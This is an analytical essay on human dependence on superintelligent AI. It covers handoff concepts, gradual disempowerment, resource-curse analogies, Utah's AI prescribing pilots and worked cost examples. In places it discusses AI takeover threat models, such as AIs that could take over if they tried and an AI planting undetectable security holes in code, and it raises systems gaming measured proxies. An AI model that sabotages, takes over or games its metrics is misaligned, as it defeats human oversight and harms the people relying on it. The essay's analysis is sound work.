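# Whether humans would be beholden to superintelligent systems even without understanding their ethical reasoning

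## What it means to be beholden to a system

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No public system fits that description today, though several companies are trying to build one. Much of the argument about such systems concerns whether they would turn against people. Another worry is that, even if they never do, people could come to depend on the systems' decisions, including the moral judgements those decisions involve, without being able to follow the reasoning.

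A hospital might use an AI system to decide who gets a donated kidney, relying on its judgments about fairness as well as its medical knowledge. If the system's choices save more patients than the doctors' would, the hospital has a strong reason to keep using it, even if nobody on the staff can explain why it weighs young patients against old ones the way it does. The same reasoning applied to budgets, treaties and courts leads to the conclusion that people would be beholden to superintelligent systems whether or not they understood the systems' ethics. Whether that conclusion is right depends a good deal on what "beholden" and "understood" mean, and both words are vague.

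### Superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the smartest people in almost every field, from science to social skills and "general wisdom". His definition doesn't specify how the intellect is implemented, so a large group of cooperating systems can count as one superintelligence. The essay *Keep the Future Human* places the threshold above "full" artificial general intelligence, which would match top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, a range of ability no single human has.

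Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes "wisdom", but a definition can't show that a system with superhuman scientific ability will also have superhuman moral judgement. A system could outdo people at nearly all intellectual work and still have bad aims. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value, and a superintelligence might be highly aligned or barely aligned.

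The debate about dependence on superintelligence uses an older, much narrower meaning of the term than the one now official in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the US Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including spam filters.

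The strongest systems of late 2026 fall short of that older meaning, but they are very good at work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found no use for any of the AI evaluations that models designed. Scoring philosophical arguments is much closer to moral reasoning than coding is, so present systems look weak in roughly the area where the argument about ethics needs them to be strong.

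### Need, discretion and deference

A person can be beholden to something by needing it, by being subject to its discretion, or by owing it deference. These usually occur together, but they don't have to, as a few examples involving patients and surgeons show.

A hypothetical patient has a failing heart valve and lives in a region with only one cardiac surgeon. The patient is a cardiologist who has read the scans and independently reached the same diagnosis as the surgeon. The patient needs the surgeon badly, but the surgeon can't legally refuse to operate, and the patient doesn't have to rely on anyone else's judgment until the anaesthetic takes effect.

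A patient under anaesthetic for a cosmetic operation hardly needs her particular surgeon, since she could have gone without the operation or chosen another clinic. But for two hours, the surgeon could do almost anything to her. Political philosophers call it domination to be subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Courts and hospital boards exist partly to reduce that power, and how far they succeed matters even when every surgeon is kind.

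Deference means accepting a judgement because of who or what made it, without having weighed the reasons. Suppose a man with a sore knee asks a retired surgeon whether he needs an operation, and she says he doesn't. She will never treat him and has no power over him. Still, if her record of judging knee problems is far better than his, he owes her judgement some deference, in the sense that he'd be foolish to overrule it on a hunch.

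American military policy already treats need and discretion separately. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June 2026 national security memorandum, President Trump directed agencies to ensure that nobody can switch off, weaken or change an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. Under the directive, US forces still need the system, but it tries to take away other people's discretion over it. That helps against a supplier who wants to shut the system off. It doesn't determine what the system itself could do, and with a superintelligence, people worry most about the system's own discretion.

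### How to measure dependence

Need comes in degrees, and a subtraction captures them. Dependence on a system is the value people obtain with it, minus the value they would get from the best alternative then available:

dependence = value with the system − value of the best available alternative

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system catches 95 of every 100 tumours, and its radiologists would catch 85 on their own. The hospital then depends on the system for 10 of every 100 tumours. If an upgrade lets the system catch 98, that dependence rises to 13. If the system instead stays the same while the radiologists, who no longer read scans unaided, slip to 70, it rises to 25. Nobody decided on that larger increase, and a hospital that tracks only the system's performance won't notice it.

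The same decay could happen in a government. A commenter on the essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that institutions can formally continue to exist while losing the competence to take back control. The commenter says people first offload the demanding decisions, which had trained their judgement.

How dependent a user is on an AI system varies with what counts as an alternative. A firm with two equally good AI suppliers depends on neither one, since it could drop either and lose only the effort of switching. It may still depend heavily on AI, since it could lose an enormous amount if both suppliers were gone and it had only its human staff. Competition among suppliers therefore reduces dependence on any one company's system but not on AI in general.

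The exit cost of a system is everything people lose when they stop using it. It consists of the shortfall in the subtraction above, for as long as that lasts, plus the burden of the transition, which includes retraining staff, rebuilding records, and getting through the months when neither the old arrangement nor the new one works properly. A high exit cost doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Giving up sewers would be disastrous for a city, but people don't object to depending on them. A high exit cost becomes a problem when people have a good reason to leave a system but would lose too much by doing so.

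Some researchers expect this dependence to spread across whole societies. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence that results when AI systems replace human work and judgement step by step, without anybody seizing power. This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the systems, and that is the starting point for the argument that dependence doesn't require understanding.

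### Comprehension, verification and trust

To comprehend a decision is to follow the reasons for it well enough to judge whether they support it. To verify a decision is to establish that it is correct or acceptable, which people can often do without knowing how it was reached. For example, a person can check a finished sudoku in a minute without knowing how it was solved. Trust is reliance beyond what a person has comprehended or verified, and trust in a judgement is deference.

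In an extreme case from November 2026, mathematicians learned that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which bear on how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Kai Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling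 it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Mathematicians who rely on computer-checked proofs still trust the checking programs and the few lines of code that state what has been proved. But they are comfortable doing so because people can read those lines and inspect those programs. Ethics has no such checker, or at least none that people agree on, so it's not obvious how much of that comfort carries over.

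### What understanding a system's ethics could mean

In the kidney example, the system might give the kidney to a 30-year-old ahead of a 60-year-old who has waited three years longer. Someone who says they understand the system's ethical reasoning could mean several things.

They might know its stated principles, which are to favour years of life gained and give some weight to time spent waiting. That is useful, but two systems with the same published principles could still rank these patients differently.

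Doctors might be able to follow the explanation the system gives. The younger patient stands to gain 25 years and the older one eight, and the system reports that the older patient's three extra years of waiting didn't make up the difference. A doctor can weigh that reason and accept or reject it, which is comprehension in the sense above. But the explanation could be a good argument for the choice and still have nothing to do with how the system made it, as happens when people rationalise their own choices.

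Or they might know the computation, meaning what happened between the patients' records and the decision. In a current system, this is a huge amount of arithmetic on numbers called weights, which a training process, not a programmer, has set. Engineers could record every step, but a reader would learn about as much about fairness from that record as from a list of a surgeon's nerve impulses. Another commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* remarks that current AIs are grown rather than constructed, and can no more interpret their own weights than a human can interpret their own neurons.

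The claim that people wouldn't understand a superintelligence's ethics is least convincing for its stated principles, which might fit on a page, and most convincing for the computation behind its decisions. It is harder to judge whether a system so much more capable than its users could explain its decisions in terms they can follow, and whether those explanations would give its real reasons. Patients don't ask for the computation inside a surgeon's head, but with surgeons they have other grounds for trust, including a shared human nature and a very long record of how surgeons behave.

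### Decision handoff and trust handoff

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), whose group wrote the AI 2027 scenario, proposed two terms for what people give up when they rely on AI. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions, either formally or in practice, as when a human signs more or less whatever the system recommends. Kokotajlo compares this arrangement to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. In a trust handoff, people rely on AI systems that could do them grave harm if the systems turned out to be untrustworthy.

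Humans can hand trust to AI systems before they hand over decisions. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase but still decides how to organise it has made a small trust handoff, because Claude could have planted security holes that the programmer would never spot. One ending of AI 2027 describes a similar situation on the scale of a civilisation. For a substantial period, AI systems could plausibly take over if they tried, while humans go on making the important decisions.

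People can also hand decisions to a system without having to trust it, most easily when little is at stake. For example, a system could order a warehouse's stock with nobody reviewing the orders, under a spending limit that caps the possible damage at a few thousand dollars. Kokotajlo offers only a hypothetical case of this at large scale, in which AI systems make all the important decisions but other AIs and humans monitor them so expertly that any attempted takeover would fail. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine and expects a big decision handoff to come after a trust handoff, possibly long after.

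Kokotajlo compares choosing whether to let an AI system make decisions to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. The board might be certain that a candidate would never lie to it or refuse to step down, and still reject them because their values would take the organisation in a direction the board doesn't want. An AI system could likewise be honest and obedient but have long-term aims that differ from its users'. Good evidence that a system won't seize power therefore doesn't settle whether people should let it make decisions.

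Some of Kokotajlo's readers doubted that the terms have clear boundaries. One pointed out that all the employees of a country's companies and government could expropriate the shareholders if they acted together, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders have handed trust to the working class. This reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how concentrated power is in a single AI. Another described a president who makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI, and called this something like decision handoff in disguise. These objections are fair, but they are weaker if both kinds of handoff are matters of degree, as Kokotajlo presents them.

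Trust handoff is close to being subject to a system's discretion, and decision handoff is roughly routine deference. Neither term describes how much people need the system or what they would lose by stopping. Both kinds of handoff can also happen gradually, without anyone deciding on them. A handover, by contrast, is a deliberate transfer to AI of final authority over society's direction. In the public dispute of late 2026 that Giella mentions, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged leaders not to allow such a transfer. A handback is the return of decisions from AI systems to people.

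### The question and the positions

If superintelligent systems came to make decisions with moral content, would people be beholden to them, in any or all of these senses, even without comprehending the reasoning? The answers divide largely over whether people could know that such a system's ethics are sound, and whether they could take decisions back after letting them go. The main positions are these:

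- Dependence would follow from better results alone, so understanding makes little difference to whether it forms.
- Dependence will come slowly and stay limited, because institutions adopt new technology slowly and keep people in the roles that matter.
- People should hand decisions over willingly to systems that reason better about ethics than they do, a case that an essay from the research group Forethought makes for "philosophically reflective AIs".
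- Dependence on even a good system would wrong people or diminish them, because they would live under a power they couldn't check.
- People can stay in charge of systems they don't comprehend, provided that they can verify the results.
- People should not build such systems, or should build them much later, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as doomed.

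## Why dependence does not require understanding

The case for thinking that people would depend on superintelligent systems, whether or not they followed the systems' reasoning, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system makes some kind of decision better or more cheaply than people do.
2. Those who delegate such decisions to it outcompete those who don't.
3. People delegate on the strength of results, without having to grasp the system's reasons.
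4. Once the system makes the decisions, the alternatives to it decay.
5. So withdrawing the system becomes unaffordable, whether or not anyone follows its reasoning.

The argument doesn't assume that the system is hostile or deceptive. A benevolent system would probably create more dependence than a bad one, since people would have fewer reasons to avoid relying on it. The conclusion is only that people would need the system, not that they would owe it deference. Still, a system that people need too much to switch off would have a lot of discretion.

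Ethics comes into it because practical decisions, such as who gets a donated kidney, have moral judgements attached.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Most of this argument is at least 25 years old. An early part came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but warned that they may do so too late. If a machine works much faster than people do, it can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also cited real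 checkers programs that learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them.

Understanding matters more in Wiener's warning than in the five-step argument. He worried that people wouldn't know in time that they should intervene, whereas on the five-step argument they might know and still be too dependent on the systems to do so. He also saw a different cause. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he attributed the danger of computers getting the upper hand to "intellectual laziness". People can correct laziness by paying attention, but if competition drives delegation, attentive people will delegate too.

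Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, observed in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that many large programs had been patched by a long series of programmers until nobody understood them. Organisations had come to rely on them anyway. He added that people can't safely change a program they don't understand, because any substantial alteration might break it. If that's right, ignorance doesn't prevent dependence and can deepen it by making the program harder to abandon.

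Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician turned terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote the earliest statement that contains nearly the whole argument. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted it in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more and more decisions simply because the machines' decisions turn out better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and by then switching the machines off would be suicidal. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) remarked that sensationalists had pounced on the quotation, when Joy's main worry was technology that copies itself destructively. The passage is still a good guide to the order of events, in which people first delegate because they like the results and lose understanding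 only later. The account also doesn't depend on any rivalry between those who delegate and those who don't.

"What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, casts doubt on the results themselves. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, which is often only a stand-in for what they want. A system that a police force uses to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes or make them harder to report. If people delegate decisions based on measured results, they could hand over a great many while the outcomes they care about get worse, and lose the ability to correct course. This makes the third premise more worrying but no less likely to be true.

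### Institutions that stop needing people

These writers all discussed people's need for machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues asked what happens when institutions no longer need people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. Some human influence is explicit, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest is implicit, because institutions run on human labour and thought. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and he has money to spend because he does useful work too. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and even an autocracy needs some cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to miss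 because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose their implicit influence, and much of their explicit influence would weaken too, since strikes have little force when nobody needs the workers. Institutions would follow whatever incentives remained, and AI systems might pursue those more effectively than people did. Problems in one institution would also spread to others, for example when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly even unable to keep themselves alive. They don't think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent this.

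The thesis adds to the five-step argument the claim that the dependence would run only one way. A coal town depends on its mine, but the mine also depends on its miners, which is why miners have been able to bargain. People who needed a system that didn't need them would have much less to bargain with. The case's six core claims don't involve comprehension. Kulveit and colleagues bring it up later, among the consequences, when they compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, living under systems they neither comprehend nor influence.

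How far institutions have served people *because* they needed them is debatable. Slave economies needed their slaves and treated them atrociously, while modern states spend enormous sums on pensioners, whose labour they mostly don't need. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the atrocities, but reply that institutions which fail to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed, a limit that would disappear if machines did the work. They could add that pensioners vote, and that today's workers expect to become pensioners. Both replies seem reasonable, but they imply that how people are treated depends a good deal on votes and law, which might outlast the need for human labour. The scenario also requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

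### What review and withdrawal cost

A careful organisation could become dependent on an AI system, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide 1,000 claims a day. The system gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs $500. A human reviewer costs $15 a claim and catches half the errors. If staff decided the claims instead, they would cost $60 a claim and get 4% wrong. For simplicity, the system is assumed to cost nothing to run.

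| Arrangement | Labour per day | Uncaught errors per day | Cost of errors | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | $0 | 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| AI system with review | $15,000 | 5 | $2,500 | $17,500 |
| Human staff | $60,000 | 40 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The average claim has a 1% chance of containing a $500 error, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it, so reviewing a claim saves

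0.01 × 0.5 × $500 = $2.50

and costs $15. Reviewing everything therefore loses the insurer $12,500 a day, and a manager who stops doing it isn't being reckless.

Withdrawing the system would then cost $80,000 − $5,000 = $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year, not counting recruitment and training. If the staff were out of practice and got 8% of claims wrong, withdrawal would cost $95,000 a day.

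This calculation does not include anyone's understanding of the system, though understanding could affect some of the figures. Reviewers who followed the system's reasons might catch more errors, but catching every error would save only $5 a claim, well short of $15. The staff might also learn from the system's reasons until they were as accurate as it was. Their errors would then cost $5,000 a day, but withdrawal would still cost $60,000 a day because most of the added cost is wages.

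Comprehension could matter much more to the error rate. The 1% figure covers only what somebody has recorded as an error. If the system were treating one group of customers unfairly in a way nobody had thought to count, someone who followed its reasons might notice. Reviewing every claim would pay for itself if the true error rate were above 6%, reviewers caught half of the uncounted errors too, and each of those also cost the insurer $500. But unfair treatment often costs a company much less than it costs the customers.

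The insurer still has a good reason to review a few claims, which is to find out whether the error rate has changed. Checking 20 claims a day costs $300. Over a 30-day month, reviewers would expect to find about three errors if the rate were still 1%, and about 18 if it had risen to 6%. So a sensible insurer would review a small sample instead of every decision. It would learn from the sample how the system was doing on average, but hardly any customers would have a person looking at their claim.

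### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is now trying a similar arrangement with medicine. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses among preapproved topical treatments. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which drew on the company's own account, physicians' involvement shrinks in stages:

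- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
- In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
- From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same loosening with slightly different details, such as one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last.

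To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions concern results, and none requires a physician to certify that she can follow how the system reached its choices. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, also appealed to a track record, saying that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

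Utah had already used this pattern for prescription renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a pilot run by the company Doctronic, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter requirements for a third company, Legion, which needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before review moves to monthly random samples.

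If none of a hundred patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. Five hundred patients without such an event would lower that limit only to 0.6%. Evidence this limited is probably acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would be a poor basis for handing over riskier decisions.

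Another limitation is that agreement with physicians is a good test only while physicians are the better judges. A better system would disagree with them when they were wrong, and those disagreements would lower its score. People who wanted to delegate to a superintelligence because of its results would need some other way to recognise a good result.

The staged approach has critics within medicine. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately, and warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, though board members did help develop the Nolla pilot. In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen complained to the state's AI office that such designs make human review "episodic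 rather than continuous" (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026). That description is accurate, and the insurer's sum shows why a company would want review to be episodic.

Utah's pilot is good evidence that people will delegate to a system because of its track record. It isn't evidence of dependence yet, because Utah still has its dermatologists and could easily end the pilot. But Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, cited a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices to KSL as reasons for trying it. A patient who can't get an appointment would otherwise go untreated, so she could come to need the app even if no one else's skills decayed.

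### Which premises need rivalry, and which a law could change

Competition is less essential to this argument than it may seem. The insurer saves $12.50 a claim by dropping review even if it has no competitors, and Utah's officials were responding to a shortage. But competition makes it harder to hold out. An insurer that kept reviewing every claim as a matter of conscience would have to charge more than one that didn't, and could lose its customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to become uncompetitive in this way. The pressure is probably not nearly as strong in hospitals or ministries. Even without competition, people could still drift into dependence because they liked the results, though they would have more freedom to stop early.

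Legislators have much more control over whether people delegate decisions to a system than over whether it decides better or more cheaply, short of preventing anyone from building it. Utah ordinarily requires a licence to practise medicine, so the company needed the state to relax its rules, however good Nolla's results were. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes them for the company for twelve months, and only for the services in its proposal. Federal law may be a further obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and questioned whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all.

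A law requiring every insurer to review every claim would also remove most of the competitive disadvantage of doing so, since all insurers would bear the same cost. It would work less well where customers could buy insurance from a company abroad.

Heavier penalties for errors make the insurer more dependent on whichever decision-maker makes fewer of them. Utah's agreement forbids Nolla to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm that its system's outputs cause, which gives the company a reason to care about errors. Suppose a similar law raised the insurer's cost per error from $500 to $3,000. Reviewing a claim would now save $15, exactly what it costs, so the insurer might well keep its reviewers. But the human staff's 40 errors a day would cost $120,000, while the system's ten would cost $30,000. Going back to the human staff would therefore cost an extra $90,000 a day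 in errors and $60,000 in wages. The total of $150,000 is twice what it was before the law.

A law could also slow the loss of alternatives, for instance by requiring insurers to keep trained staff in reserve. It would have to start early because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, firms and workers stop investing in skills once they expect AI to take over the work, which may be well before it does. A reserve would only stop dependence from growing, since even with a full staff the insurer would still lose $75,000 a day by withdrawing the system.

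The argument's last step is its weakest, because the premises establish only that withdrawal would be costly, and "unaffordable" is a much stronger claim. A loss of $75,000 a day would ruin a small insurer, but a very large one could absorb it. The argument also needs many organisations to rely on such systems at once, or the systems to run something that people can't live without. That seems likely if superintelligent systems do most of a society's important work, but we can't infer it from a single company's accounts.

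### What full comprehension would change

Understanding can end dependence when the system supplies an idea. Suppose a system discovers that a blood test predicts which patients are about to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Once doctors understand the finding, they can order the test themselves and no longer need the system for that purpose. The insurer, however, relies on its system for cheap and accurate labour, and understanding how one claim was decided doesn't make the next one any cheaper for a person to decide. Similarly, the cardiologist with the failing heart valve still needed the surgeon, even though he understood his diagnosis as well as the surgeon did.

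Even when understanding a system doesn't end people's dependence on it, it can improve the terms of that dependence. People who follow the system's reasons can object to a particular decision, or notice when the measured results are good but the real ones are bad. They can also better modify the system without breaking it, which was Weizenbaum's concern, and better judge when staying with it does more harm than leaving would. These benefits are limited by the problem of speed that Wiener raised. An explanation that people finish working through a month after a decision can improve later decisions, but it doesn't help anyone the first one harmed.

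Moral judgement seems to involve both principles and the work of applying them. In the kidney example, the hospital could read the system's stated principles, reject the weight they give to waiting time, and set its own. It would then rely on the system only to forecast how many years each patient would gain. This would reduce the hospital's dependence, and it would be feasible as long as the moral part of the decision could be expressed as a rule that a committee could debate. If good moral judgement instead required weighing thousands of details afresh in every case, doctors might understand every explanation and still be unable to make such judgements nearly fast enough themselves. They would then need the system for its ethics as well as its forecasts.

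## How dependence would form in the economy, government and technical systems

An insurer that depends on an AI system has a problem with its own accounts. The problem is harder if its suppliers, bank and regulator also depend on AI, because an insurer that stopped using its own system would still have to deal with theirs. Dependence on that scale would form in different ways in the economy, in government, and in the technical systems that both run on.

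### Wages as a source of influence

Most people's implicit influence on the economy comes from earning and spending money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Nobody designed this arrangement to give ordinary people influence, and rich people have much more of it.

If AI systems did the work more cheaply than people, the money that now goes to wages would go to whoever owned the systems and the chips, land and electricity they run on. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over the new tasks as well. The supply of AI workers can also grow faster, because a firm with one good AI accountant can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing,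 while training a thousand people takes years.

Wages could be a misleading guide to how far dependence had gone, since they could rise even when people's position wasn't secure. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to nothing over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the share reaches zero. This is probably because the remaining human tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, until so few are left that workers crowd into them. However, labour's share of income had held steady for a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025, which is decent evidence that the process hadn't got far by then.

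### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off and may even get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous.

Suppose, for illustration, that an economy's total spending is $100 billion a year, of which households account for $70 billion. After AI takes over most work, the total rises to $1,000 billion, and households, now living on dividends and state payments, spend $140 billion. Their spending has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen from 70% to 14%. If households want a valley for farmland and AI firms want it for data centres, the firms can easily outbid them.

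The same bidding could push up the price of necessities. If food, housing and heating cost four times as much, $140 billion would buy only what $35 billion did before. People would be able to afford half as much of these necessities as they used to, while national statistics showed a boom. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because serving AI firms would pay better. Entertainment could still be abundant, because it relies more on thinking, which would be cheap, than on expensive land.

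Kulveit and colleagues count even the comfortable outcome as an enormous loss. A smaller human share of spending could matter because AI firms' spending might not sustain the production of things people need. A citizen of Luxembourg seems to manage with a negligible share of the world's spending, but most of the rest comes from other people, who also want food, clean water and housing, and their demand sustains the farms and factories that Luxembourgers buy from.

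Owning shares in those firms would help, though perhaps less than people hope. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who observes that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is much better evidence that shareholders might lose relative power than that they might become destitute.

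Households in the invented economy would have a strong reason to keep the AI systems running even after losing most of their influence, because their income would come from what AI produces and no longer from their own work. Switching the systems off would cut their spending from $140 billion to $70 billion at best, and further if they had lost the skills for their old jobs.

### The intelligence curse

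The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone wanting it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask what powerful people and organisations would gain from it. In their account, governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because those people bring in money as taxpayers and employees, and partly because they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. AI that did people's work would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

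Drago and Laine compare such AI to oil in a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on its citizens. Such states often neglect their people, since a government funded by a resource earns nothing extra by building better schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it won't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs. They accept that parents would still want human teachers, but worry that nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that job losses would begin with hiring freezes and move up the ranks through waves of layoffs.

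State revenue is one way to judge how close a country is to this. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest the curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' accounts start to look like those of the resource states. By that test, rich countries are still a long way off.

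The historical evidence for a resource curse is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arise largely because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states out of fear. Drago and Laine reply that rulers could change their minds later, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might make revolt hopeless.

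Norway did better still. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person, and Drago and Laine credit the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. They also cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that established democracies have a good chance of handling AI wealth well. Norway is an easier case than AI, though, because its people kept working and paying taxes, so the government still needed them.

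Two firms already earn nearly nine-tenths of AI startup revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The figure leaves out giants such as Google, and AI startups' total revenue is tiny next to a national economy. It supports Drago and Laine's prediction about who would collect the money from AI, but it isn't evidence that states have begun to rely on that income.

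### Systems that set prices, credit and supply

A firm may find its AI system hard to drop because of what other firms' systems do. Take a hypothetical food wholesaler that sells $1 million of goods a day and keeps 2% of that, or $20,000, as profit. Its AI system revises prices every ten minutes, and so do its competitors' systems. If the wholesaler goes back to human buyers, who revise prices once a day, its prices will often be out of date. When the market price of tomatoes jumps at noon, other firms' purchasing systems will empty its warehouse at the morning price. When the price drops, nobody will buy from it. If a tenth of its sales went at prices 8% too low, it would lose

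$1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.08 = $8,000 a day,

or 40% of its profit, even if its human buyers were excellent and cost nothing.

If every wholesaler returned to daily prices at the same time, this loss would disappear, because no buyer would be quick enough to exploit anyone. Leaving can therefore be fairly cheap for a whole industry even when it would ruin a single firm that left alone. Each firm could truthfully say it had no choice, but the industry could still leave if somebody could organise it.

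The wholesaler would become more dependent on the system as its bank and hauliers came to rely on the system's data. Suppose the bank sets the wholesaler's interest rate from a live forecast of its stock and sales, and the hauliers plan their routes from the same data. Without the system, the wholesaler would pay more to borrow and wait longer for lorries. Giving up the system would become hard at about the point where its trading partners stopped supporting the slower way of doing business, much as some shops have stopped taking cash.

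These systems also make moral choices. In a shortage, the supply system decides which towns get food first, and the credit system decides whose business survives a bad month. A wholesaler that thought those choices unfair would have to give up its cheap loans to avoid taking part.

Economic dependence on superintelligent systems is a projection. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms have handed some decisions about trading, logistics and product recommendations to algorithms, but individual people still guide most economic activity. They expect close human oversight to become harder as AI work gets faster and more complex. This may happen first in financial markets, where speed is most profitable.

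### Governments that need fewer people

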